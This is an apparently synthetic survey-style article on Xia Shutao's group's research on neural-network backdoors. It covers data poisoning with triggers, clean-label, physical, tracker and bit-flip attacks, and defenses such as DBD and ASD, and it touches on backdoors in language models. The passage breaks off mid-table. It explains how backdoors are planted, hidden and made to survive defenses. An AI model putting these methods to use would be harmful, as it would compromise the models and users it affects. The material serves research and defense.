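# Xia Shutao (夏树涛) on backdoor attacks and defenses for neural networks

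## Xia Shutao's career and the survey "Backdoor Learning"

Xia Shutao (夏树涛, Shu-Tao Xia on most of his English-language papers) is a coding theorist and machine-learning researcher at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. He and his students have written many papers on backdoors in neural networks. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model. The model acts normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The group has built such attacks, designed ways to train clean models on suspect data, and used backdoors as marks of ownership. The group's survey of the field, *Backdoor Learning* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), lists Xia as last author. IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems published it in January 2024.

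### From coding theory to AI security

According to *Shu-Tao Xia*, his staff page at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School, Xia earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Nankai University in 1992 and a doctorate in information theory and coding there in January 1997. He then spent a year as a visiting scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He has worked at Tsinghua's Shenzhen school since January 2004, became a professor in 2007, and directs its Institute of Computer Science and Technology. He teaches information theory and channel coding, and all six National Natural Science Foundation grants on his project list concern codes. He still publishes in this area, with a 2026 paper on the weights of codes listed in *Shutao Xia*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. AI security is one of four research fields on his staff page. The Chinese version, *夏树涛*,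 includes large-model security in that field's name and adds topics such as privacy attacks.

Most of the backdoor papers list a junior researcher first and Xia last, the usual place in this field for the head of a laboratory. Yiming Li, first author of the survey, earned a mathematics degree from Ningbo University in 2018 and then became a doctoral student at the Shenzhen school. Yong Jiang, a professor there, co-wrote many of the same papers. Li (2023), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, summarized his dissertation, which covered watermarks as well as attacks on image classifiers and object tracking. Jiawang Bai led work on attacks that alter a model's stored weights, and Kuofeng Gao led work on a training-time defense, which trains a clean model on data that may be poisoned. Yinghua Gao, Mengxi Ya, Guanhao Gan and Linghui Zhu led other papers. Xia shares the views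 on backdoors in these papers with his co-authors.

### A backdoor in 2,500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker picks 2,500 of the training images, stamps a small white square into the bottom right corner of each, and changes its label to "airplane". The altered images are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set, 5 percent, is the poisoning rate. The square is the trigger and "airplane" is the target label. The attacker releases the dataset and does nothing more. A network trained on it recognizes ordinary cats and trucks about as well as one trained on the original images, but it classifies a cat with a white square in the corner as an airplane. BadNets, by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, works this way, and Li, Jiang and colleagues credit it as the first backdoor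 attack in deep learning.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Benign accuracy (BA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a BA of 93.65 percent on CIFAR-10 for one common network that had not been attacked. An attacker wants the backdoored network to stay close to that figure, so that a user who checks only BA sees no sign of the attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images with the trigger that the model gives the target label. If the attacker stamps the square on the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes, and the model labels 8,910 of them "airplane", the ASR is 99 percent.

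A person looking through the 2,500 images poisoned by BadNets will find cats and trucks labeled as airplanes. A clean-label attack removes that clue by keeping the correct labels on its poisoned samples. The attacker can then alter only true airplanes, and since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 of them for training, 2,500 poisoned samples would take up half the class. The network is also less likely to learn the trigger, since it can already recognize these images by their wings. Early clean-label attackers therefore distorted the images first, to make the real features harder to use. Even so, Li, Jiang and colleagues judge clean-label attacks generally less effective than those that change labels.

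"Backdoor Learning" also distinguishes backdoor attacks from adversarial examples and classical data poisoning. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a finished model. Its maker needs no access to training but usually has to query the model many times to find the right alteration. A backdoor attacker interferes before the model is finished and then has the trigger ready to use. Classical data poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, so a test on held-out data exposes it, but the same test does little to detect a backdoor. The survey attributes backdoors to the "excessive learning ability" of neural networks, which have enough capacity to learn a link between a white square and a label along with everything else.

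### Who controls the training

How much an attacker can do depends on what the victim has obtained from someone else. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe three situations and list which parts of the process each side can change in each one. "Training schedule" means settings such as the learning rate, and "inference pipeline" means the steps between an incoming image and the model's answer.

| What the user takes from a third party | What the attacker controls | What the user controls |
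|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training set | Training set, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| A training platform | Training set, training schedule | Trained model, inference pipeline |
| A finished model | Training set, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model if the user has its files |

A user who starts with a poisoned dataset can still do everything, including cleaning the data. When an outside platform, such as a rented cloud service, trains the model, the user sends in a clean dataset and the platform may secretly swap it. The platform cannot change the network's structure without the user noticing, and the user can still fine-tune the returned model on a few trusted images. A user who reaches a finished model only through an online interface can do little except process the images before sending them.

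With each step down the table, the attacker has more control and the defender has less. An attack that needs only a poisoned dataset therefore also works for a malicious platform or model supplier, who can do everything a dataset supplier can. Defenses carry over in the opposite direction. Every user can apply a defense that needs only the inference pipeline, but somebody who downloaded the finished model can't use one that filters the training set.

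### One formula for many attacks

For attacks that poison image data, Li, Jiang and colleagues propose a single objective. The trigger and the network's weights should together make this sum as small as possible:

R_s + λ₁·R_b + λ₂·R_p

R_s, the standard risk, is the probability that the network misclassifies an ordinary image. R_b, the backdoor risk, is the probability that it fails to give a triggered image the label the attacker chose. On test images, R_s is one minus BA and R_b is one minus ASR. R_p, the perceivable risk, is the probability that a person or a program detects a poisoned image. In the objective, R_s is computed on the untouched part of the training set, and R_b and R_p on the poisoned part. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ reflect how much the attacker values success and concealment, respectively.

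BadNets is the case in which the trigger is fixed, λ₂ is zero because a visible square is acceptable, and λ₁ is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. This value of λ₁ comes from ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all 50,000 images. That average is 47,500/50,000 times the error on the clean images plus 2,500/50,000 times the error on the poisoned ones. Dividing by the first fraction gives R_s + (2,500/47,500)·R_b, so λ₁ is about 0.053. (In practice, training uses a smooth stand-in for the error count, such as cross-entropy.) The victim's own training therefore carries out the attacker's optimization, so the attacker only needs to control the dataset.

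For invisible attacks, λ₂ is infinite, so concealment becomes a strict requirement and a poisoned image may differ from its original by at most a small distance ε. The formula in the 2022 version of the survey has the inequality reversed. It defines an image as detected when the distance is at most ε, which would forbid the faint triggers it is meant to allow.

The same notation yields most of the survey's categories. An attack is optimized if the attacker searches over many possible triggers, and sample-specific if each image gets its own trigger. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image receives the same label. An all-to-all attack shifts triggered images from each class to another, for instance from class 3 to class 4, and so defeats defenses that look for a single target. A semantic attack uses something already in the scene, such as a green car, so the attacker need not edit any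 image at test time. Physical-world triggers form another category. The formula does not cover attacks without poisoned data, in which the attacker changes stored weights or adds a malicious module to the network.

The framework works better as a classification of attacks than as a theory of them, because it does not estimate how many poisoned images an attack needs or which triggers a network will learn easily.

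### Locks, keys and defenses

Li, Jiang and colleagues compare a backdoor attack to opening a door with a key. The attack works only if the model contains a backdoor, the input contains a trigger, and the two match. A defender can stop it by breaking any one of these conditions.

Breaking the match takes almost no computation, less than the other options. Shrinking or flipping each incoming image may move or distort the square enough that the model no longer responds to it. Removing the trigger means rejecting suspicious inputs at test time. One such method lays other pictures over the incoming image and checks whether the model's predictions change. They vary for an ordinary photograph, but the model keeps predicting the target label for an image with a strong trigger.

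Most of the literature concerns the third route, removing the backdoor itself. Some defenders retrain a suspect model on clean images or prune neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Neural Cleanse, a widely cited method from 2019, tries to find a small pattern for each class that would make the model assign images to it. It then identifies the class whose pattern is abnormal and uses that pattern to repair the model. Other defenders filter the training data or change the training procedure, as in the decoupling method that Yiming Li co-developed. The survey also includes in this category classifiers that check whole models for backdoors so that users can reject infected ones, although this prevents deployment without removing the backdoor.

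Nearly all these methods are empirical, meaning that they rely on patterns observed in known attacks and offer no guarantee. Neural Cleanse and similar defenses, for example, assume that one trigger works for many images, and attackers got past many of them by giving each image its own trigger. This is an adaptive attack, one designed to beat a known defense, and Li, Jiang and colleagues concede that later adaptive attacks can bypass almost all empirical defenses. Certified defenses come with a proof. Most use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the data and guarantees that the model's prediction cannot change if the attacker's alteration stays below a certain size. The proof covers only attacks that satisfy its assumptions, which real attacks usually do not, and the survey rates certified defenses as weaker than empirical ones in practice.

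The survey ends with five research directions that respond to this position. The authors want better defenses that need less computation, including ones that work without access to the model's files. For attacks, they want triggers designed systematically instead of by rules of thumb, more study of semantic and physical attacks, and work on tasks other than image classification. The fifth direction is to explain why a backdoor forms and what happens inside the network when the trigger appears, which they call the "holy grail" of the field. This is probably the most important direction for defenders, because without such an explanation each defense relies on a regularity that the next attacker can remove.

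### Was it the first survey, and what has dated

The abstract of *Backdoor Learning* presents it as the first comprehensive survey of the field, but the dates only weakly support that claim. Li, Jiang and colleagues cite six other reviews, which they call concurrent. One of these, *Deep Learning Backdoors* by Shaofeng Li and colleagues, went online in July 2020, shortly before theirs. Another, by Yansong Gao and colleagues, followed later that month with "a comprehensive review" in its title. In their introduction, Li, Jiang and colleagues write that three of the six cover limited research and the other three classify methods simply by what the adversary can do. This supports their narrower claim, also in the introduction, to have produced the first systematic taxonomy of attacks and defenses, although it relies on their own description of the other reviews. In February 2022, a year and a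 half after the two July 2020 reviews appeared, the abstract still stated that a systematic review was missing.

*Backdoor Learning* is more seriously out of date on language models. It covers natural language in about a paragraph, mainly on classifiers that judge sentiment or detect spam, where the trigger might be a neutral sentence inserted into a review. By 2025 there were separate surveys of backdoors in large language models. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, classified training-time attacks and the defenses against them, and Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences*, followed the subject from image networks to language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, lists several new points where an attacker can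 introduce poison: pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in-context learning, where the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Attacks through in-context learning do not fit the table in *Backdoor Learning*, because an attacker who works through the prompt interferes with the inference pipeline, the one component that the table puts beyond the attacker's reach in every scenario.

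The measures are also dated. ASR assumes a target label, which a conversation doesn't have. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Zhiyang Xia (not Xia Shutao), Shang and Zhang (2026) poisoned counseling dialogues so that a trigger word steers the model's advice over many turns. The data filters they tested missed nearly all the poisoned dialogues. Xia Shutao's group has moved in the same direction, and dblp lists 2025 papers from it on backdoors that jailbreak language models and on removing backdoors from models that combine images and text.

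### Two toolkits

New attacks keep defeating earlier defenses, so the field needs a common way to test both. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), on which Xia is again the last author, presents a Python library of 13 attacks and 10 defenses. Nine of the attacks only poison data, the other four also control the training, and none edits a finished model. Users can supply their own images and networks and run attacks and defenses together or separately. They can also insert the trigger at any step of the image processing, whereas most earlier code added it only at the end. This makes it easier to imitate a real attack, in which the victim crops and resizes images that already contain the trigger. Li's dissertation summary also mentions a benchmark built on the library, but the library's code repository has carried a notice that it is "coming soon".

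Another team, led by Baoyuan Wu, carried out the large comparison. They implemented 20 attacks and 32 defenses and ran 11,492 attack-defense pairings across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. Wu has written papers with Xia and commented on a draft of the survey.

Most defenses in these tests removed BadNets easily. Blended, a 2017 attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, was much harder to remove, so it is the more informative baseline for a new defense. Most defenses also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets, so success on CIFAR-10 alone is weak evidence that a defense will work on larger problems.

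Less intuitively, after defenses fine-tuned the model on clean images, the remaining ASR rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined one clean-label attack to find out why. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, the backdoored model classified 99 percent of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed its weights and left the backdoor largely in place. At 10 percent, it classified only 92 percent correctly, and correcting those errors also disrupted the backdoor. An attacker who expects this kind of defense may therefore do better with 2,500 poisoned images than with 5,000.

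## Attacks on images, object trackers and stored weights

BadNets puts the same square in the same corner of every image, in training and in use. Xia's group studied what happens when the square moves, and later attacked systems other than image classifiers. In the simplest of these attacks, the attacker needs only poisoned training data. In the work on trackers, the attacker controls the whole training process, and in the work on stored weights, the memory of the victim's device.

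### Why a fixed trigger fails

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues trained two common image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. They stamped a three-pixel-wide black-and-gray square on a quarter of the training images. The ASR was 100 percent with the square in its usual corner, but fell below 50 percent when they moved it two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width. Darkening the gray pixels also lowered the ASR sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

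The network had apparently learned to respond to a particular pattern in a particular place. Li and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced its predictions. For an ordinary triggered image, these pixels were mainly on the square. After the team shrank the image slightly, the influential pixels were on the object instead, and the network recognized it correctly.

A defender can exploit this without knowing what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues tested two defenses against BadNets, a blended attack and a clean-label attack. One defense mirrored each incoming image. The other shrank it by four pixels and placed it at a random position on a black background. They then strengthened each attack by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. The table gives the ASR in percent for VGG-19.

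| Attack | No defense | Mirroring | Shrinking by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| BadNets, strengthened | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Blended, strengthened | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Clean-label | 95.6 | 95.7 | 3.7 |
| Clean-label, strengthened | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |

Mirroring failed against the original clean-label attack because its trigger looks the same when mirrored. Mirroring lowered BA by less than one point in every test, and shrinking lowered it by about three to four points. Neither needs any training, whereas Neural Cleanse took about 30,000 seconds on VGG-19 and 80,000 on ResNet-34. Noise and color changes were much less useful because they don't move the trigger. The strongest noise reduced the BA of a ResNet-34 with the BadNets backdoor to 36.4 percent, while its ASR stayed at 100 percent.

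The blended attack in this comparison used a faint small square, so its result does not apply directly to the version that covers the whole image. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used a trigger made of noise optimized to mislead networks. Mirroring reduced the ASR to 3.6 percent on VGG-19 and 0.7 percent on ResNet-34, but Neural Cleanse left it at 100 percent on both.

The strengthened attacks succeed because the attacker minimizes the average error over many random versions of the trigger instead of one fixed version. The network then has to link the label to the square wherever it appears. The attacks withstand only the range of changes used in training. When Li and colleagues shrank images by more than the four pixels the attacker had prepared for, the ASR dropped sharply again. An attacker who expects this can train on a wider range, but that lowered the ASR of the clean-label attack,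 which had fewer poisoned images.

The low-compute defenses probably protect someone who downloads a poisoned dataset less than the table suggests. Li and colleagues cropped their training images at random before adding the ordinary trigger, so the square always stayed in one place. A victim who crops and flips the poisoned images would train the network on moved triggers, as the strengthened attack does.

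### From the screen to the street

A camera changes a trigger's size, position and color in much the same way. In the workshop version of the study, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The strengthened BadNets model assigned the target label to all the photographs, while the ordinary one did not. This supports the explanation, but the paper shows only a few photographs and gives no success rate. In its own survey, the group nevertheless calls the method an ["important step"](Li and colleagues) toward attacks in real applications.

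Other groups have tested physical triggers more broadly. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that everyday objects that a person wears or holds can trigger backdoors in face recognition, and that the leading defenses of the time consistently failed. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) confirms that physical conditions can greatly weaken a trigger that works only if it looks the same as it did in training. *FIGhost* (2025), which describes a fluorescent-ink attack on traffic-sign recognition, still lists sensitivity to the environment as a weakness of digital triggers. It adds that stickers and similar objects affect every system that passes, and that someone has to go back and remove them.

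### Making a tracker lose its object

An object tracker receives a video and a box around one object in the first frame, and must draw a box around the same object in every later frame. It does not choose from a list of classes, so the attacker has no target label. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts the attack as successful if the tracker loses the object, whatever it follows instead. The paper assumes that the attacker has full control over training and then releases the finished tracker for download.

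They attacked siamese trackers, which run the same feature extractor on a template cut from the first frame and on the region of the current frame where the object should be. The tracker compares the two sets of features to find the object. An obvious way to plant a backdoor is to reverse the labels on triggered frames, so that boxes on the object count as wrong and boxes elsewhere count as right. This worked on SiamFC, the oldest of the three trackers tested, but hardly at all on SiamFC++, which has additional parts that help locate the object. The reversed labels affect only one part.

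Li and colleagues instead changed the features on which all these parts depend. If x is the search region, z the template, b the feature extractor, and x′ and z′ the same pictures with the trigger, the attacker tries to make this sum large:

‖b(x) − b(x′)‖₁ + ‖b(z) − b(z′)‖₁

Each term adds up the differences between the features of an ordinary picture and those of its triggered copy. Training alternates between increasing this sum and reducing the tracking error on clean frames. The tracker still works on ordinary video, but the features of a triggered template no longer resemble those of the object it shows.

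"Few-shot" refers to the number of video frames that contain the trigger during the attack, not the number of training examples. The trigger appears only in the first frame in the one-shot version, and in the first 10 percent of frames in the few-shot version. This can be enough because the tracker keeps using the template from the first frame and searches each new frame near its previous prediction, so an early mistake affects later frames.

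The trigger was a black-and-white square covering 1 percent of the search area, and the attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training data. Precision measures how closely a tracker follows the object's center. On OTB100, a standard set of 100 videos, the backdoored SiamFC++ had a precision of 84.0 percent without the trigger, against 84.4 percent for a clean tracker. The backdoored tracker's precision fell to 25.5 percent with the trigger in the first frame, and to 16.3 percent with the trigger in the first 10 percent of frames. The clean tracker still reached 80.9 percent with the trigger in the first frame, so the square alone did not cause the failure.

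The backdoor was less well hidden in SiamRPN++. On the GOT10K dataset, the backdoored tracker had a success rate of 63.5 percent without any trigger, compared with 78.2 percent for the clean version. A user who knew the expected score could notice the gap of almost 15 points.

Li and colleagues also filmed an iPad and a person, each with the printed trigger attached. The backdoored tracker drew boxes that were much too small and, in the iPad video, eventually followed the wrong object. These videos show that the attack can work in the physical world, but two objects are too few to estimate how often it would.

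Existing defenses did little against the attack. After fine-tuning on clean samples, precision on triggered videos remained more than 40 points below precision on ordinary ones. Pruning 5 percent of the channels in the network's last layers reduced precision on ordinary videos from 84.0 to 51.0 percent but barely affected the attack. These defenses came from work on classifiers, and none was designed against separated features. The preprocessing tests covered colors and noise but excluded changes that move the object, such as mirroring. A defender could mirror the whole video and then mirror the predicted boxes back, so this simple defense from the earlier study may still be worth testing.

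The three trackers date from 2016 to 2020. The one-shot result depends on the template staying the same after the first frame, so it may not hold for trackers that update theirs. A 2023 paper by the group, listed by dblp, applies the idea of an attack without a target label to object detection.

### Changing one prediction by flipping bits

An attacker with access to a device's memory can make a model misclassify an image without altering the training data or the input. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes a few stored bits so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. The attack needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the model's structure, its weights and where they sit in memory, can flip any bit there, and has a small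 set of clean images.

Devices often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number to save space. Flipping the first bit changes the number by 128, while flipping the last bit changes it by one. A classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying image features by weights and adding the results. A large change to a weight matters most for images in which the corresponding feature is strong. The attacker therefore looks for a few weights that strongly affect the chosen image but have little effect on most other images.

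Bai and colleagues consider only the final weights for two classes, the image's correct class and the attacker's target. If b is the list of their original bits and b̂ the altered list, the problem is to minimize

L₁(b̂) + λ·L₂(b̂), with at most k bits of b̂ different from b

L₁ is zero once the target class scores higher than the others by a set margin and the correct class falls far enough behind. L₂ measures errors on the clean images, and λ sets how much they count. The attacker calculates the changes in advance on a copy of the model, so the victim's model needs no retraining.

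In an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 512 final features, the two classes have 8,192 bits between them, too many to try every combination. Bai and colleagues temporarily let each bit take any value between 0 and 1, so they can use gradient-based methods, which need continuous values. The full list of bits is then a point in a high-dimensional cube, and they also require this point to lie on a sphere that passes through the cube's corners. Only the corners meet both conditions, and at a corner every value is exactly 0 or 1. They have no proof that the procedure always converges, but it did in their experiments.

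They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, one at a time. ASR here means the share of those images that received the chosen label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ASR was 100 percent for the 8-bit ResNet-18, with an average of 7.37 flips, and accuracy on other images fell only from 69.50 to 69.41 percent. Attacking VGG, a wider network, took about 70 flips. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 5.57 flips for the 8-bit ResNet, but accuracy dropped from 92.16 to 88.20 percent, which makes the attack much easier to notice than the ImageNet result suggests.

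Two existing defenses increased the number of flips the attack needed but did not stop it. For the ImageNet ResNet, a training method that pushes weights away from zero increased the average to 51 flips, and doubling the network's width increased it to 8.5. The ASR remained 100 percent in both cases. These tests are demanding for the defense because the attacker knew the defended model's weights and could calculate new flips for it. The tests do not include systems that detect the memory tampering itself.

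Later papers changed what the attacker controls. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) put the single-image attack and a triggered attack into the same framework. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) developed a triggered version that works on many images, optimizing the bit flips together with a trigger made of faint noise and slight pixel shifts. This is a real backdoor because it needs a trigger. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) returned to a single chosen image without a trigger, but let the attacker train the model before releasing it. The released model classifies the chosen image correctly, so inspecting its behavior reveals nothing wrong, but flipping one bit makes it malicious.

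| Work | What the attacker changes | What the model misclassifies | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2021 | Stored weights | One chosen image | 7.37 on average (ResNet-18, ImageNet) |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022, trojan version | Stored weights and the input | Images with the trigger | 10, for an ASR of 95 percent (ResNet-18, ImageNet) |
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | Training and stored weights | One chosen image | About 1 on average |

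The number of flips matters because real tools limit which bits an attacker can flip. According to Dong and colleagues, a leading tool can flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte block of memory. In the 8-bit ResNet-18, the final weights for one class take up 512 bytes. If each class's weights are stored contiguously, the weights for both classes occupy at most four blocks. That allows at most four flips, but the 2021 attack needs seven on average. The one-bit attack avoids this limit, but its attacker must supply the model and later tamper with the victim's memory.

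The attack requires weights stored as small whole numbers. Dong and colleagues point out that people often download open language models in this compressed form. The 2021 results, however, concern a single label from an image classifier. A language model's answer consists of many successive predictions, so changing one would not necessarily give an attacker control over the answer.

### Other tasks and tighter constraints

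Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so an attacker can choose a target class for one kind of object instead of the whole image. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced such an attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*. Their attack succeeded, but *ConSeg* (2025) reports that existing attacks on segmentation usually perform poorly because they must change the labels of so many pixels, and it proposes a stronger one.

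Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person, whom the attacker may not know in advance. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorted training samples into clusters and gave each cluster its own trigger sound, so that one of the sounds might match the unknown speaker. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used clicking sounds to target up to 50 speakers, with success rates of up to 95.04 percent. It also extended the attack to verification, where the success rate reached up to 90 percent, but only if the enrolled voice closely resembled the targeted one.

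For 3D point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, routine cleaning can remove added points and random rotation can weaken a rotated trigger. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, therefore bent each shape slightly and in its own way. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, still describe existing attacks as vulnerable to preprocessing, and hide their trigger in other data such as reflection intensity. (Xia did not co-write the well-known ICCV 2021 attack that gives each image its own trigger, although Yiming Li did.)

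dblp lists several papers from the group that change the task or add a constraint:

- **Image retrieval by hashing (2023).** The system finds similar pictures by comparing short binary codes, so the attacker has to influence which pictures it returns. The poisoned samples keep their correct labels.
- **SIBA (2024).** The trigger must be both sparse and invisible, so the attacker can change only a few pixels, and each only slightly.
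- **Sample selection for clean-label attacks (2023).** The attacker chooses which images of the target class to poison.
- **BadCLIP (2024).** The target is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the attack works through the learned prompts that adapt it to a new task.

The group has also studied ways to raise the running cost of multimodal and language models.

BadCLIP brings backdoors closer to current systems that combine images and text, but physical triggers for such systems have received less attention. A 2024 paper that Xia co-wrote uses everyday objects to attack agents that navigate by following written instructions. In 2025, *FIGhost* still described physical attacks on vision-language models as little explored.

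## Training a clean model on poisoned data

Someone who downloads a suspect dataset still controls how a network learns from it, and training-time defenses rely on that control. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai et al., 2023), with Xia as last author, introduced his group's main training-time defense, adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD). ASD builds on decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), by Kunzhe Huang, Yiming Li, Baoyuan Wu, Zhan Qin and Kui Ren. Xia is not an author of DBD, but his student Yiming Li is joint first author.

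### DBD: features first, labels later

A backdoor connects a trigger to a label, so a network trained without labels can't learn that connection. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, plotted how networks represent poisoned CIFAR-10 images. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster. After self-supervised training, which uses no labels, they lay close to images of their true class. For example, a cat image with a white square as its trigger lay near other cat images.

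DBD uses this in three steps:

1. It trains the feature extractor, meaning everything except the final layers, on unlabeled images for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The network learns to give similar features to differently cropped and recolored copies of the same image. These alterations also damage many triggers.
2. It freezes the extractor and trains the final layer on all the images with their labels. It then ranks the images by loss, a measure of how badly the network's prediction fits the label, and trusts the half with the lowest loss.
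3. It deletes the labels of the other half and fine-tunes the whole network by semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled images.

On CIFAR-10, DBD kept the attack success rate below 2 percent against four attacks, with a benign accuracy of about 90 to 92 percent. When Huang and colleagues replaced the self-supervised extractor with an ordinary one, the attack success rate returned to between 98 and 100 percent. Without the third step, benign accuracy was only about 82 percent.

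In the second step, a poisoned sample has a high loss because it looks like a labeling mistake, such as an image with a cat's features labeled "airplane". Researchers call such mistakes noisy labels, and Xia co-wrote ICML and CVPR papers on them in 2018. DBD takes its loss function, symmetric cross-entropy, from a 2019 noisy-label paper by Yisen Wang and colleagues, because this function widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples.

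The comparison with noisy labels has limits. A network has to memorize ordinary labeling mistakes one by one because they have little in common, but it can learn poisoned samples all together because they share a trigger and a label. In clean-label attacks, the poisoned samples are also correctly labeled, so there is no wrong label to find.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Yige Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the fact that networks learn poisoned samples quickly. In the version that Gao and colleagues tested, ABL trains on the full dataset for 20 epochs and sets aside the 1 percent of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned. It trains on the rest for 70 epochs, then spends five epochs making the network unlearn the samples it set aside.

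ABL treats a low loss as a sign of poison because its network has already trained on the poisoned labels and learned the trigger quickly. DBD learns its features without labels, so they conflict with the poisoned labels, and it treats a low loss as a sign of a clean sample.

### ASD: two pools that change during training

ASD divides the dataset into a clean pool, which keeps its labels, and a polluted pool, which loses them. The network learns from both by minimizing

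Σ L_s(x, y) over the clean pool + λ·Σ L_u(x) over the polluted pool

L_s measures errors on labeled images. L_u compares the network's prediction for an unlabeled image with a label that the method guesses from the network's earlier predictions, and λ sets the weight of L_u. An image of a cat with a white square can still be useful in the polluted pool, because once the method removes the "airplane" label, the network will probably classify the image as a cat and so learn to ignore the square.

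ASD reselects the clean pool every epoch, so a poisoned sample included in one epoch can be excluded in a later one. The pool grows during training on CIFAR-10.

| Epochs | Images in the clean pool | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 10 trusted "seed" images per class, plus the lowest-loss images of each class, with 10 more per class every 5 epochs | 100, rising to about 1,200 |
| 60 to 90 | The half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss | 25,000 |
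| 90 to 120 | The half whose loss falls least on a trial copy of the network | 25,000 |

During the warm-up, ASD takes the same number of images from every class. When Gao and colleagues dropped this rule, the small pool became unbalanced and accuracy collapsed. From epoch 60, ASD ranks the whole dataset together. All the poisoned samples have the target label, so choosing class by class at this stage would bring more of them into the pool. A version that did so failed against BadNets at a 20 percent poisoning rate.

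Ranking by loss leaves out some clean images that are hard to recognize, such as a cat in an unusual pose, because their losses are as high as those of poisoned samples. When Gao and colleagues skipped the last stage, BA stayed at about 80 percent.

The last stage, called the meta-split, separates these two groups by how fast the network learns them. ASD copies the network, trains the copy for one epoch on the entire poisoned dataset with all its labels, and compares each image's loss before and after. It then discards the copy, so the backdoor the copy has begun to learn never reaches the original network.

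| Kind of image | Loss before | Loss after one epoch | Fall in loss | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean image | Low | Low | Small | Clean |
| Hard clean image | High | Still high | Small | Clean |
| Poisoned image | High | Near zero | Large | Polluted |

A network learns poisoned samples quickly because thousands of them follow the same simple rule. Each hard clean image is difficult for its own reasons, so learning one helps little with the next. Wu and colleagues found direct evidence for this in a blended attack, where the weight changes that would reduce the loss were larger for poisoned samples than for clean ones, and more alike from sample to sample.

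They also found exceptions with BadNets, where the loss on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, perhaps because the random alterations used in training damaged the small square trigger. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that the assumption that models learn poisoned samples early usually holds for large triggers and high poisoning rates but fails for weak attacks.

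### Results against six attacks

Gao and colleagues compared ASD with DBD, ABL and two methods that use 2,500 clean images to repair a trained model. Fine-pruning removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the model. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to retrain the original. The table gives BA and ASR in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5 percent, or 2.5 percent for the clean-label attack.

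| Attack | No defense | ASD | DBD | ABL | NAD | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9 / 100 | 93.4 / 1.2 | 92.3 / 0.8 | 93.8 / 1.1 | 88.2 / 4.6 | 93.9 / 1.8 |
| Blended | 94.1 / 98.3 | 93.7 / 1.6 | 91.7 / 0.7 | 91.9 / 1.6 | 85.8 / 3.4 | 92.9 / 77.1 |
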